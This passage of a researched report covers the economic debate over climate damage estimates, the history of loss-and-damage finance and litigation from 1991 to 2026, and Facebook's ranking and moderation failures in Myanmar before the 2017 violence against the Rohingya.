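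Many economists remain unconvinced that warming has a lasting effect on growth. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2022) found that studies linking growth to the level of temperature disagree on whether the effect is positive or negative. Studies in which only a change in temperature affects growth agree that warming does harm, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reviews the same dispute and concludes that modelling an effect on the level of output, rather than on its growth, gives narrower and more robust ranges. It cites Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz, who found no lasting effect on growth in regional data. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested how well different models predicted years not used to fit them, and were also sceptical of a growth effect. Burke and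 his co-authors reply with a simulation in which the model that predicts better gives the wrong answer about heat, because it treats unrelated trends as an effect of temperature. The simulation shows that this error is possible, but can't show that it occurred in the real data.

*Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when temperatures rise 0.01°C a year faster than the historical norm, world economic growth per person falls by 0.05 percentage points. The slowdown is persistent but not permanent, and how much a country loses depends on how quickly it adapts. *The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes* (2025) separates lasting warming from year-to-year swings and finds that lasting warming lowers growth in international and European data, but not clearly in American data.

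A more radical objection is that the historical record can't answer the question at all. Pielke (2026), in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, describes and endorses Curtin and Burgess's argument for this view. The objection seems too strong for hot countries, where several methods show harm that lasts for years. It is more persuasive about the distant future, for which nobody has data.

Estimates of the damage and of who bears it depend heavily on the model. *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage*, a 2023 version of the study, estimated that a tonne emitted in 1990 had done only $4 of damage by 2020, compared with $180 in the later version. It put the worldwide damage from American emissions at about $2 trillion, of which India bore $293 billion. When the team added the delayed effects of heat, the world total rose fivefold but India's loss less than doubled, so India's share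 fell from about 15% to 5%. This is probably because cold countries gained from warming in the earlier model, which offset part of the losses elsewhere, and those gains mostly disappeared once the delayed effects were included. It is therefore still uncertain whether rich, cool countries have gained or lost from warming, but the evidence that hot countries have lost is much stronger.

The $1,840 of future damage is the weakest of the main figures. It assumes that heat will keep slowing growth until 2100 as it did between 1961 and 2019. A reviewer in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* found this very questionable, since countries facing large losses have good reason to spend more on adapting. The estimated damage was smaller when Burke and his co-authors let the effect fade by 2100 or let economies slowly recover. Their main version also uses a high-emissions scenario, which will look pessimistic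 if the fall in emissions that the Global Carbon Project projects for 2026 continues. In that high-emissions scenario, warming cuts world growth from 2% a year to 1%, leaving output in 2100 less than half of what it would have been. Other estimates of the loss by 2100 are lower. HeraldNet's *Comment* cites one of 40% from the University of New South Wales, and Barker, in *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, notes that the 2015 curve implied 23%, about nine times the economist William Nordhaus's figure.

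### The starting year and the missing losses

The damage attributed to each country depends on the starting year and the method of counting emissions, and no calculation can settle which choices are fair. Burke and colleagues start counting emissions in 1990, when governments could no longer say they didn't know about warming, and also report results for 1980 and 1960. Exxon's scientists had warned its managers by 1977, so starting later than that may be generous to some companies. An earlier start shifts responsibility towards countries that industrialised first. In the country-by-country estimates from 2022, starting in 1960 raised the damage attributed to many European countries by more than 400% and raised it only modestly for developing countries. Counting emissions where people consume goods rather than where factories make them lowered the damage attributed to China by 9% and raised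 it for some European countries by 10% to 20%.

A reviewer also objected to estimating each country's damage by removing its emissions alone. If each extra tonne does more harm than the one before, treating every country's emissions as the last ones added would exaggerate the total. When Burke and his co-authors cut all other countries' emissions by up to 70% in their model, the damage from American emissions changed by less than 2%. The objection makes sense in principle but seems to matter little for emissions since 1990.

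GDP leaves out many of the losses from climate change. Another reviewer pointed out that negotiations over loss and damage began with rising seas, which the method barely captures, and that it also misses most storms and floods. Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines and the 2022 floods in Pakistan were central to those negotiations. Damage to a house doesn't directly reduce GDP, and rebuilding it can raise GDP. Deaths reduce GDP only through lost production. Carbon Brief's *Loss and damage* (2022) describes a glacier in the Peruvian Andes whose disappearance some Quechua people connect with the departure of their gods, a loss that has no market price. Stanford University quotes Diffenbaugh as calling the estimates conservative for such reasons. That is fair for losses outside GDP, but leaving them out doesn't correct the estimates if they exaggerate the effect on growth.

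### Retractions and corrections

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan (Retraction Watch 2025). The paper had projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar studies. Removing the Uzbek data brought the result close to earlier estimates.

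Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, raised a separate problem: the economies of nearby regions tend to rise and fall together, so a thousand regions provide much less independent evidence than a thousand unrelated places would. Ignoring this made the results look more certain than they were. In a statement from PIK (2025), the researchers broadly accepted the criticisms and said the changes were too substantial for a correction. They now estimate a 17% loss of income by mid-century instead of 19%, with a wider range. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* reports that the losses are even more unequal than in the original estimate. Schötz thinks the revision still overlooks links between distant regions in the same economic zone.

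A second dispute, over the heat-wave research, began in 2026. Callahan and Mankin had used their 2022 results in a 2025 paper, where they attributed $28 trillion of losses to 111 fossil fuel companies. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake* (2026), Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of research on climate damage, argues that journals should retract both papers. He reran the calculations, building on a reanalysis by the statisticians Abraham Wyner and Ryan Brill, and reports a loss of $28 trillion with temperatures in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin. If he is right, this is a serious error, because the size of a loss can't depend on the temperature scale. He also found that the calculation treated currency crashes as falls in production and a change of data source in Honduras as a sudden boom. After he corrected these problems and a fault in the calculation's alignment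 of time lags, the results ranged from a $2 trillion loss to a $5 trillion gain.

The 2026 estimates for American and Chinese emissions don't have these errors. Burke and his co-authors used national data, so breaks in regional records don't affect them, and they adjusted growth for inflation. Their curve includes both temperature and its square, so changing the scale doesn't change the result. But their estimates and the retracted paper's both depend on detecting a small effect of heat in growth figures that wars, recessions and policy affect far more, so modest changes to the data or the model can change the results substantially.

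### What poorer countries gained from fossil fuels

Fossil fuels also raised incomes in many of the countries that warming has hurt. India's inflation-adjusted income per person more than tripled between 1990 and 2020, while coal supplied most of its electricity. About half of Indians had electricity in the early 1990s, and nearly all do now. In China, growth that relied heavily on coal helped lift nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty in four decades, by the World Bank's count.

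Most of these gains came from fuel that India and China burned themselves, so they are not a benefit of American emissions. But India also gained from industry elsewhere, through export markets, machinery and medicines. The attribution method removes American carbon dioxide but keeps the American customers and research that fossil fuels helped to pay for. The $500 billion is therefore an estimate of what that carbon dioxide cost India, and doesn't show whether India would be richer if the United States had never industrialised.

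For emissions since 1990, though, the realistic alternative was a cleaner American economy, not the absence of one. France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, emits less than a third as much carbon dioxide per person as the United States. To the extent that America could have prospered with lower emissions, India's gains from trade are no reason to disregard the damage. Those gains also don't determine what anyone owes. Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026) notes that the 2026 study treats that as a moral and legal question.

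Countries that stayed poor throughout have gained the least to offset their climate losses. Niger's average temperature is about 28°C, most of its people live by farming, and it emits roughly 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year. Its people have received vaccines and mobile phones from abroad, but they have not had the decades of fossil-fuelled growth that paid for power grids and hospitals elsewhere.

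## Claims for payment for climate damage, 1991 to 2026

### From an insurance pool to a fund

In 1991, while governments were still negotiating the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Industrialised countries would fund the pool, which would compensate low-lying countries for damage once the sea had risen past an agreed level. Each contributor's share of the cost would be the average of its share of the contributors' total national income and its share of their total carbon dioxide emissions. Vanuatu adapted this formula from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents, which split costs by income and reactor capacity.

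Industrialised countries refused, mainly because they did not want an open-ended bill or a rule that countries must pay because of their emissions. The 1992 convention kept only a mention of insurance among the measures countries should consider. Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu declared that by joining it they were not giving up any claims under international law on state responsibility.

Developing countries pressed the demand strongly again at the Warsaw conference of November 2013, which opened days after Typhoon Haiyan had killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. They wanted a body with its own money, separate from the arrangements for adaptation, because nobody can adapt to the loss of an island. Richer countries wanted to keep the subject under adaptation, which they already supported through aid, and feared that a separate category would look like admitting a debt. Todd Stern,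 the chief American negotiator, had warned a month earlier that talk of reparations would only antagonise politicians and voters in rich countries. The conference created the Warsaw International Mechanism, which researches, coordinates and advises but has no money to give to disaster victims. The University of Sheffield's *COP30 in Belém* reports that a review in 2025 added regular reports on loss and damage and a permanent group of experts.

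In Paris in 2015, poorer countries wanted the treaty itself to cover loss and damage. They got Article 8, in which countries recognise the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage. The United States agreed only after negotiators added a paragraph to the accompanying decision stating that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". John Kerry, then Secretary of State, explained that Congress would never accept an agreement that created a legal remedy. The paragraph stops anyone from basing a claim on Article 8, but contains nothing about claims based on other law. Several island states again declared that they kept their rights to make such claims.

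Developing countries proposed a finance facility at Glasgow in 2021, but richer ones offered three years of discussions instead. The next year, floods in Pakistan, which was chairing the developing countries' negotiating group, killed more than 1,700 people and caused about $30 billion of damage and losses. The European Union had argued that existing channels would be faster than a new fund, which would take years to set up. Near the end of the 2022 conference in Egypt, it offered to accept a fund that concentrated on the most vulnerable countries and drew on more donors, by which it mainly meant China. The United States then dropped its opposition too. The new fund covers economic and non-economic losses from sudden disasters and slow changes such as rising seas, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. Countries had put the subject on the agenda only on the understanding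 that the outcome would not involve liability, so poorer countries got the fund without any acknowledgement that they were owed the money.

### How the Fund works

Contributions to the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage are voluntary, and no formula determines how much a country should give. When the Fund opened for pledges in Dubai in late 2023, Germany and the United Arab Emirates each promised $100 million, the United States promised $17.5 million, and China promised nothing. In the founding decision, governments "urge" developed countries to provide support and "encourage" others to do so. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, reports that rich countries' board members were still resisting the word "urging" in July 2026, when the Fund's fundraising plan was under discussion. They lost that argument but blocked a pledging event for the same year.

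The World Bank hosts the Fund's secretariat and looks after its money. Richer countries favoured the Bank because it already had the staff and financial systems to start quickly. Many developing countries wanted an independent institution. They objected to the Bank's fees, its habit of lending rather than giving grants, and the influence of the United States, which has always chosen its president. They accepted the Bank for a four-year trial, on conditions that included direct access to the Fund for every developing country. *From Plans to Action* (Mwale, Gaulin and White, 2026) reports that the Fund's board agreed in April 2026 to let grants go straight into national budgets. The board was still trying to resolve possible conflicts between the Bank's agreements and the conditions of the trial. A review due to begin in 2027 could lead to the Fund leaving the Bank.

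In its first phase the Fund offers grants of $5 million to $20 million per project, from a total the board initially set at $250 million (Daily Tribune (2025)). Rich countries' board members had cut that total from about $300 million, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. Half of the total is reserved for small island states and the least developed countries, a UN category of 40-odd very poor states. Grants don't add to a country's debts after a disaster. Applicants also don't have to prove whose emissions hurt them, so they avoid the statistical disputes over attribution. The drawback is that no contributor's payment depends on the harm it has done.

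### What countries have received

In mid-May 2026 the Fund had pledges of $822 million from 27 contributors. Contributors had signed agreements for $592 million of this and had paid in $456 million. By 7 July the available money had risen to $474 million, Palmuu reports, including $27 million in promissory notes that the Fund had not yet cashed. Pledges worth $197 million still had no signed agreement, and some signed contributions are not due until 2028. In October the total pledged was still just over $820 million, according to *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026).

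Demand has grown much faster. By the June deadline, 119 countries had sent in 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. The board responded at its July meeting by raising the first phase to $342 million, enough for about 12% of the requests by value, or 20 to 22 projects. Zahra Hdidou of the consultancy E Co. explains that the board had meant to approve the first grants at that meeting but postponed the decision to December because nearly 100 requests had arrived on the last day. The four most advanced proposals came from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, puts their combined budget at $77.4 million.

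No project had received any money by the end of November 2026. SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026), published on 30 November, describes disaster-hit countries as still waiting. Nepal has come closest to being paid. On 26 August an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas set off floods that killed more than 1,400 people and left thousands missing. World Weather Attribution, a research group, found that warming had helped to destabilise the mountainside by thinning glaciers and thawing frozen ground. Nepal asked the Fund for $20 million, the most it allows for one project. On 22 October the board provisionally set aside $21.6 million. The extra $1.6 million is presumably an oversight fee, since the four proposals awaiting approval include fees of about the same percentage.

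Arasu's report for the Associated Press calls the $20 million grant to Nepal the Fund's first payout, but CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) reports that the grant still needs final approval. Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, adds that the board agreed reluctantly and attached conditions. Nepal puts the cost of recovery and reconstruction at $4.7 billion, so the grant would cover less than half of one per cent of it. In Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026), the country's climate negotiator, Raju Pandit Chhetri, says that Nepal requested the money for emergency relief and that it would be "a peanut" if spent on rebuilding.

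Delegates still had the floods in mind at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, which ended on 22 November. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed pact, which had no clear commitment to curb fossil fuels or increase climate finance. On loss and damage, the least developed countries wanted the text to call on developed countries to make "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". Several delegations, including China's, wanted rules for releasing money quickly, so that the next disaster would not require an emergency board meeting. New Zealand replied that new guidance was premature before the Fund had approved any requests, and the EU objected to micro-managing the board. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final text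 mentions neither rapid payment nor the importance of adequate funding, and only encourages the board to learn from its experience so far, including with Nepal.

The sums involved differ by several orders of magnitude:

| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Estimated damage to India by 2020 from American emissions since 1990 | about 500 billion |
| Estimated yearly need of developing countries by 2030 | 200 to 400 billion |
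| Requests to the Fund | 2.8 billion |
| Total pledged to the Fund | 0.82 billion |
| Set aside for the first phase, excluding Nepal | 0.34 billion |
| Paid to projects by the end of November 2026 | 0 |

The estimate of yearly need comes from the Independent High-Level Expert Group on Climate Finance. All the pledges since 2023 total 0.2% to 0.4% of one year's need, or about 12 cents per person in developing countries. American emissions since 1990 had caused roughly $7 trillion of damage outside the United States by 2020, according to the estimates in the previous section. The American pledge is $2.50 for every $1 million of that damage. The damage and the need are both very uncertain, but even if these estimates were ten times too high, the Fund would still be tiny compared with either.

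Countries also receive money from other sources after disasters. Soon after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, Jamaica received about $240 million from a catastrophe bond and a regional insurance scheme, which covered less than 3% of its $8.8 billion of damage. Its request to the Fund was still waiting for a decision more than a year later. Vulnerable countries pay the premiums for such insurance, sometimes with donors' help, whereas richer countries would have paid into Vanuatu's insurance pool. Official aid from major donors fell by 23% in 2025, according to an OECD figure cited by Arasu, so a government can easily fund a loss-and-damage pledge by cutting something else. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, warns that the Fund could remain "a largely empty shell".

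### The International Court of Justice

Meanwhile, Vanuatu went outside the climate negotiations to try to establish a duty to pay for climate damage. In 2019, law students at the University of the South Pacific began a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. Vanuatu's government took up the campaign, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what states are legally required to do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail to do it.

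The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. It found that states have duties under the climate treaties and also under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. The customary duties still apply to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. They require states to use "due diligence", or every means reasonably available to them, to prevent significant harm to the climate. A government can breach this duty by failing to regulate companies, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels without enough care. The Court also rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties replaced the general rules on state responsibility. The exclusion of liability that the United States had obtained in Paris therefore doesn't protect countries from claims under general law.

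To prove causation, the Court said, a claimant must show that climate change caused or worsened a particular loss, and then how far a particular state's conduct contributed. The link must be "sufficiently direct and certain", which the Court considered difficult but not impossible to show. Attribution studies can help with both steps, but the estimate of India's losses from American emissions has a wide margin of error, and a court would have to decide whether it is certain enough. The estimate also covers all American emissions since 1990, but a state is responsible only for its wrongful conduct. India would therefore need to show how much lower American emissions would have been if the United States had taken reasonable care.

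Under the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), a state owes full reparation, which may include money, if a claimant can prove a breach and the resulting damage. The Court named no offender and ordered no payment, because an advisory opinion isn't binding. To obtain a binding judgment, a country would have to sue another, and the ICJ can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1986, and China has none in force. In early 2026 Vanuatu circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that followed up the opinion and proposed an international register of climate damage. The American government urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft.

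### Suits against companies

People harmed by warming can sue a company in its home country without any government's consent. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that has grown as the glaciers above it melt. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, which had never operated in Peru. Researchers had attributed 0.47% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the eighteenth century to RWE, so he asked the company to pay about €17,000, the same share of the cost of protecting the town.

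In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm dismissed Saúl Luciano Lliuya's claim against RWE. The court's experts had put the chance that a flood would reach his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. But they accepted much of his legal argument. German law lets owners demand that others stop interfering with their property, and the judges held that this could apply to a large emitter on another continent. They found that neither RWE's permits nor the emissions of millions of others excused it, and that the company could have foreseen the danger from about the mid-1960s. If the threat had been serious enough, RWE might therefore have had to pay its share.

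Other courts need not follow that reasoning, since the court decided the case on the flood risk. Even if Lliuya had won, the town would have needed payments from more than 200 emitters of RWE's size to cover the whole cost. The case also took almost ten years.

Four residents of Pari, a low-lying Indonesian island, are bringing a similar claim in Switzerland. They want the cement company Holcim to compensate them for flooding, contribute to flood defences and cut its emissions. Holcim argues that elected legislatures should decide climate policy. In December 2025 a court in Zug agreed to hear the case but did not rule on causation or payment. Holcim said it would appeal. By the end of 2025, judges had accepted that large emitters could owe compensation, but neither of these suits had produced a payment.

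### The case against liability

Most past emissions were lawful. Governments licensed the power stations, their citizens wanted the electricity, and no rule limited carbon dioxide emissions, so it seems unfair to penalise people for them now. Supporters of liability reply that compensation need not be a penalty. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a lawful smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms across the American border. That is a fair reply, but the tribunal dealt with only one smelter and one valley. The ICJ's duty of due diligence also gives less support for charging states for every tonne, because a state that took all reasonable steps would not have breached that duty, however much carbon dioxide it still emitted.

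Early emitters also did not know that they were doing harm. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he expected this to take centuries and thought it would be pleasant. How far ignorance excuses a country depends on when it emitted. Britain emitted only about a fifth of its fossil carbon dioxide after 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report. The share is about 45% for the United States and more than half for the world. Ignorance is a strong defence for Victorian Britain's emissions but a poor one for any country's recent emissions. The decades in between are harder to judge, because scientists warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965 but disagreed for years about how serious the effects would be.

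Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that a climate claim against a whole country wrongly holds some people responsible for what others did. An American born in 2000, for example, had no part in the emissions of 1950, and neither did the parents of many immigrants. But states routinely bind later generations. In 2015 British taxpayers finished repaying money their government borrowed in the 1830s to compensate slave owners. People born later also inherit the roads, universities and savings that fossil fuels helped to pay for. This seems a reasonable basis for asking them to contribute, though not for deciding how much, because foreigners enjoy some of the benefits too.

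The identity of the victims also complicates claims over early emissions. If Britain had never burned coal, different couples would have met and had different children, and hardly anyone now alive in India would exist. It is therefore odd for Indians today to claim that Victorian coal made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It has much less force against claims over recent emissions, because a farmer born in 1980 would exist whether or not Americans had emitted carbon dioxide in 2010.

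Posner and Weisbach's practical objection is harder to answer. They expect each government to sign only treaties that it thinks benefit its own country, so a treaty based on past guilt would fail. They would rather fight poverty directly than send money through a climate treaty to countries where some recipients are well off. The history since 1991 supports their prediction about treaties, because richer countries agreed to a fund only once it carried no liability. But voluntary giving has produced less than a billion dollars in pledges, and the people harmed had no say in the agreement.

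All these objections are weakest for emissions since 1990, but limiting claims to that period would change who pays. China would owe nearly as much as the United States for damage up to 2020, although it still counts as a developing country under the climate convention and has no duty to provide finance.

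## Facebook in Myanmar, 2011 to 2018

### The Rohingya and the violence of 2017

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a country with a large Buddhist majority. Successive governments have treated them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh, and a 1982 law left most of them without citizenship. The army drove about 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991–92, though many later returned. In 2012, fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine killed scores of people and forced 140,000 from their homes. Five years later, about 127,000 people, mainly Rohingya, still lived in camps and settlements they could not leave without permission, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022).

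On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group called ARSA attacked police and army posts in northern Rakhine, and its fighters also massacred Hindu villagers. The army responded by attacking the whole Rohingya population in what it called "clearance operations". Soldiers, often with help from local vigilantes, burned hundreds of villages, raped women and girls, and killed thousands of people. More than 700,000 Rohingya, over 80% of those living in northern Rakhine, fled to Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in the refugee camps that at least 6,700 people had died violently in the first month. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) puts the number of deaths at 10,000 to 25,000. Myanmar's government denied the allegations, while UN investigators called for the country's top generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

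### How Facebook became the internet

In 2011, when decades of military rule formally ended, hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. Amnesty puts internet use at 0.23% of the population, while *Facebooking in Myanmar* (Kyaw, 2019) puts it at about 1%, or 500,000 people, about 80% of whom already used Facebook. A SIM card cost more than $200. The government then let in two foreign phone companies, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar, and the price fell to as little as $2 (Reuters, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, 2018). By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and most buyers chose smartphones.

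Phone companies competed for these new customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data. Telenor's former head in Myanmar told Reuters that his company had done this on its own initiative. In July 2016 Facebook and the state phone company added two free services: Free Basics, which offered a simple version of Facebook and a few other sites, and Facebook Flex, which offered a version without pictures. Phones usually came with the Facebook app installed, and shop staff often opened an account for the buyer. In *Extreme Speech in Myanmar* (2019), Ronan Lee describes often meeting users who did not know that the internet contained anything beyond such apps. Facebook users rose from about 1.2 million in 2014 to 21 million in January 2019, according to Melbourne Asia Review, which puts Facebook's share of the social media market at more than 99%.

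Facebook let people who had grown up with censored newspapers read independent news, publish their own opinions and talk to relatives abroad. It also served as a business directory, a marketplace and a search engine. Rohingya used social media to communicate with each other without going through government censors. *Myanmar Media in Transition* (2019) describes hopeful new forms of expression, which the violence has tended to overshadow. Nobody seems to have measured these gains as Robert Jensen measured the effect of phones on Kerala's fish markets, but so many people joined that the gains were probably large. But most users had few other sources to check rumours against, and they tended to trust posts from friends, monks and officials.

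### How engagement-based ranking works

Facebook does not show users every available post in the order in which people wrote them. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely users are to click, comment on or share them. For each post, software predicts these probabilities from what the user and other people have done before. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the post with the highest score first. The real system uses many more signals, but a simple version with made-up weights could look like this:

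Score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 5 × P(share)

Suppose a woman in Mandalay has two new posts waiting on Facebook: a cousin's wedding photo and a false rumour that Muslims are hiding weapons in a nearby mosque.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Rumour | 5% | 8% | 6% | 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.75 |

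The formula ranks the rumour first, although she is four times as likely to like the photo. If she shares the rumour, her friends may see it too, and their reactions can raise its score for other people. The formula also gives the same weight to a comment that calls the rumour a lie as to one that calls for revenge.

Something like this apparently happened in Myanmar. After deadly riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook supported a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", by giving users stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which campaigners wanted people to put on hateful posts. Matt Schissler, an American researcher who worked with activists in Myanmar, told the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang that Facebook's software counted the stickers as a sign that people enjoyed the posts, and so spread the posts further. In the example above, if stickers raised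 the chance of a comment from 8% to 12%, the rumour's score would rise from 0.75 to 0.95.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice gave more weight to comments and to posts from friends and family. Critics have blamed this change for making feeds angrier, but it came too late to have contributed to the attacks of August 2017. Facebook was already ranking posts by engagement before the change. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that starting in 2017 the software gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like.

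Amnesty argues that Facebook's ranking and recommendations actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Much of its evidence comes from internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, most of which date from 2019 and 2020. In 2020, for example, staff investigated a video by Wirathu, a monk notorious for attacking Muslims, whom Facebook had banned in 2018. More than 70% of the video's views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. Chaining accounted for 53% of the time people in Myanmar spent watching videos on the platform.

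This is good evidence that Facebook was promoting hate in Myanmar in 2020, but weaker evidence about 2017. The company had some earlier warning from its own research. An internal presentation in 2016, on political groups in Germany, attributed 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups to Facebook's recommendation tools. But no public data show how ranking changed people's feeds in Myanmar in the months before the attacks. An aid worker told Amnesty that in 2017 the vilest comments got the most reactions and appeared first. His account fits how ranking works, but he could not see what the same feed would have looked like without it.

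Facebook also paid people to produce popular articles through Instant Articles, a programme that reached Myanmar in 2016 and let publishers earn advertising money from articles shown inside the app. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar belonged to legitimate news organisations, compared with two in 2017 and none in 2018. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who then worked in Yangon, found that clickbait and fake news sites had replaced them. Many of these sites spread claims that Muslims were hiding weapons or preparing for holy war, and their owners could earn ten times an average salary. Some owners supported the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader, and seem to have been interested mainly in the money. Rio's figures cover the relevant years, unlike most of the leaked documents, but they measure engagement with whole websites, not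 specifically with anti-Rohingya articles.

### Too few people who could read Burmese

Facebook's rules already banned comparing ethnic groups to animals or calling for violence against them, but someone had to read the posts to enforce the rules. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. Using Reuters' figures, and Melbourne Asia Review's for users in 2014, we can compare the number of reviewers with the number of users:

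| | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.2 million | 1 | 1.2 million |
| 2015 | 7.3 million | about 4 | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | 18 million | about 60 | 300,000 |

Between 2014 and 2015 Facebook hired more reviewers but fell further behind because the number of users grew faster. The company, now called Meta, has never disclosed how many reviewers it had in August 2017, and sources disagree about the number in 2018. Frenkel and Kang report only five Burmese speakers in April of that year, perhaps because they left out contractors. Reuters counted 60, most of whom worked in Kuala Lumpur for the outsourcing firm Accenture.

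Reviewers mostly worked through posts that users had reported, rather than searching for hate speech. But until 2015 the reporting form was in English, which most people in Myanmar could not read. A former reviewer in Manila told Reuters that when he and his colleagues did not understand a post's language, they said so and left Facebook to deal with it. In June 2017 visiting Facebook staff told Rio that the company dealt with reports in six hours on average. Her organisation tested this and found that Facebook took more than 48 hours to answer most reports, when it answered at all.

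When Facebook did respond to reports, its answers were often wrong. One Rohingya teacher told Amnesty that he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 without any result. UN investigators reported one post four times. It called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly helping the investigators, and commenters were urging people to kill him, but each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the investigators used a personal contact. By then users had shared it more than 1,000 times, and months later at least 16 copies were still online.

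Reviewers would have cost Facebook very little. Those in Kuala Lumpur earned $850 to $1,000 a month, so 60 people's wages came to at most $720,000 a year. Facebook's profit in 2017 was $15.9 billion, about 22,000 times as much. Management, offices and Accenture's own profit would add to the bill, but Facebook could plainly have afforded as many reviewers in 2014. The more likely reason it didn't hire them is that Myanmar brought in little advertising revenue and had little political influence in the United States. A former employee told Amnesty that the company was reluctant to hire dedicated staff for every country and did so only for the "important" ones.

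### Text that computers misread

Automated detection worked badly in Burmese, partly because of how phones in Myanmar stored text. Computers store each character as a number, and most of the world uses a shared list of these numbers called Unicode. Most phones in Myanmar instead used a font called Zawgyi, which gave some of the same numbers to different characters. Zawgyi also allowed the same word to be stored in several ways that looked identical on the screen. A program searching for a slur in its Unicode spelling could therefore miss the same slur in Zawgyi.

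Reuters found a post from August 2017 that urged people to kill every Muslim they saw in Myanmar. Facebook's tool translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, but one of its officials acknowledged that this system also had difficulty with Burmese script. The change to Unicode was slow because text typed in one encoding looked garbled in the other, and people didn't want to switch before their friends did. According to the Lowy Institute, the government promoted the change only after the Rohingya crisis.

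Better fonts would not have solved the whole problem. The insult *kalar*, which people in Myanmar use for Muslims and people of South Asian descent, also occurs in the Burmese words for "chair" and "chickpea". Facebook admitted in June 2017 that it was having trouble removing the insult without also removing harmless posts. The company did not create Myanmar's font problem, but the problem increased Facebook's need for human readers, and it knew by 2014 that it had very few.

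### Warnings from 2013 onwards

Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker, went to Facebook's headquarters in California in November 2013 to warn a vice president, Elliott Schrage, about hate speech in Myanmar. One page at the time was called the "Kalar Beheading Gang". Schrage put her in touch with the company's project for spreading internet access and with two other officials. She told Reuters that none of them could deal with the actual problem. Schissler spent much of 2014 giving Facebook staff examples, including a page whose name promised a genocide of Muslims. Facebook took that page down, but activists had to complain for six weeks before it removed a post about an aid worker. The first reviewer had looked only at the photograph, because the user had reported the photograph and not the threatening words above it.

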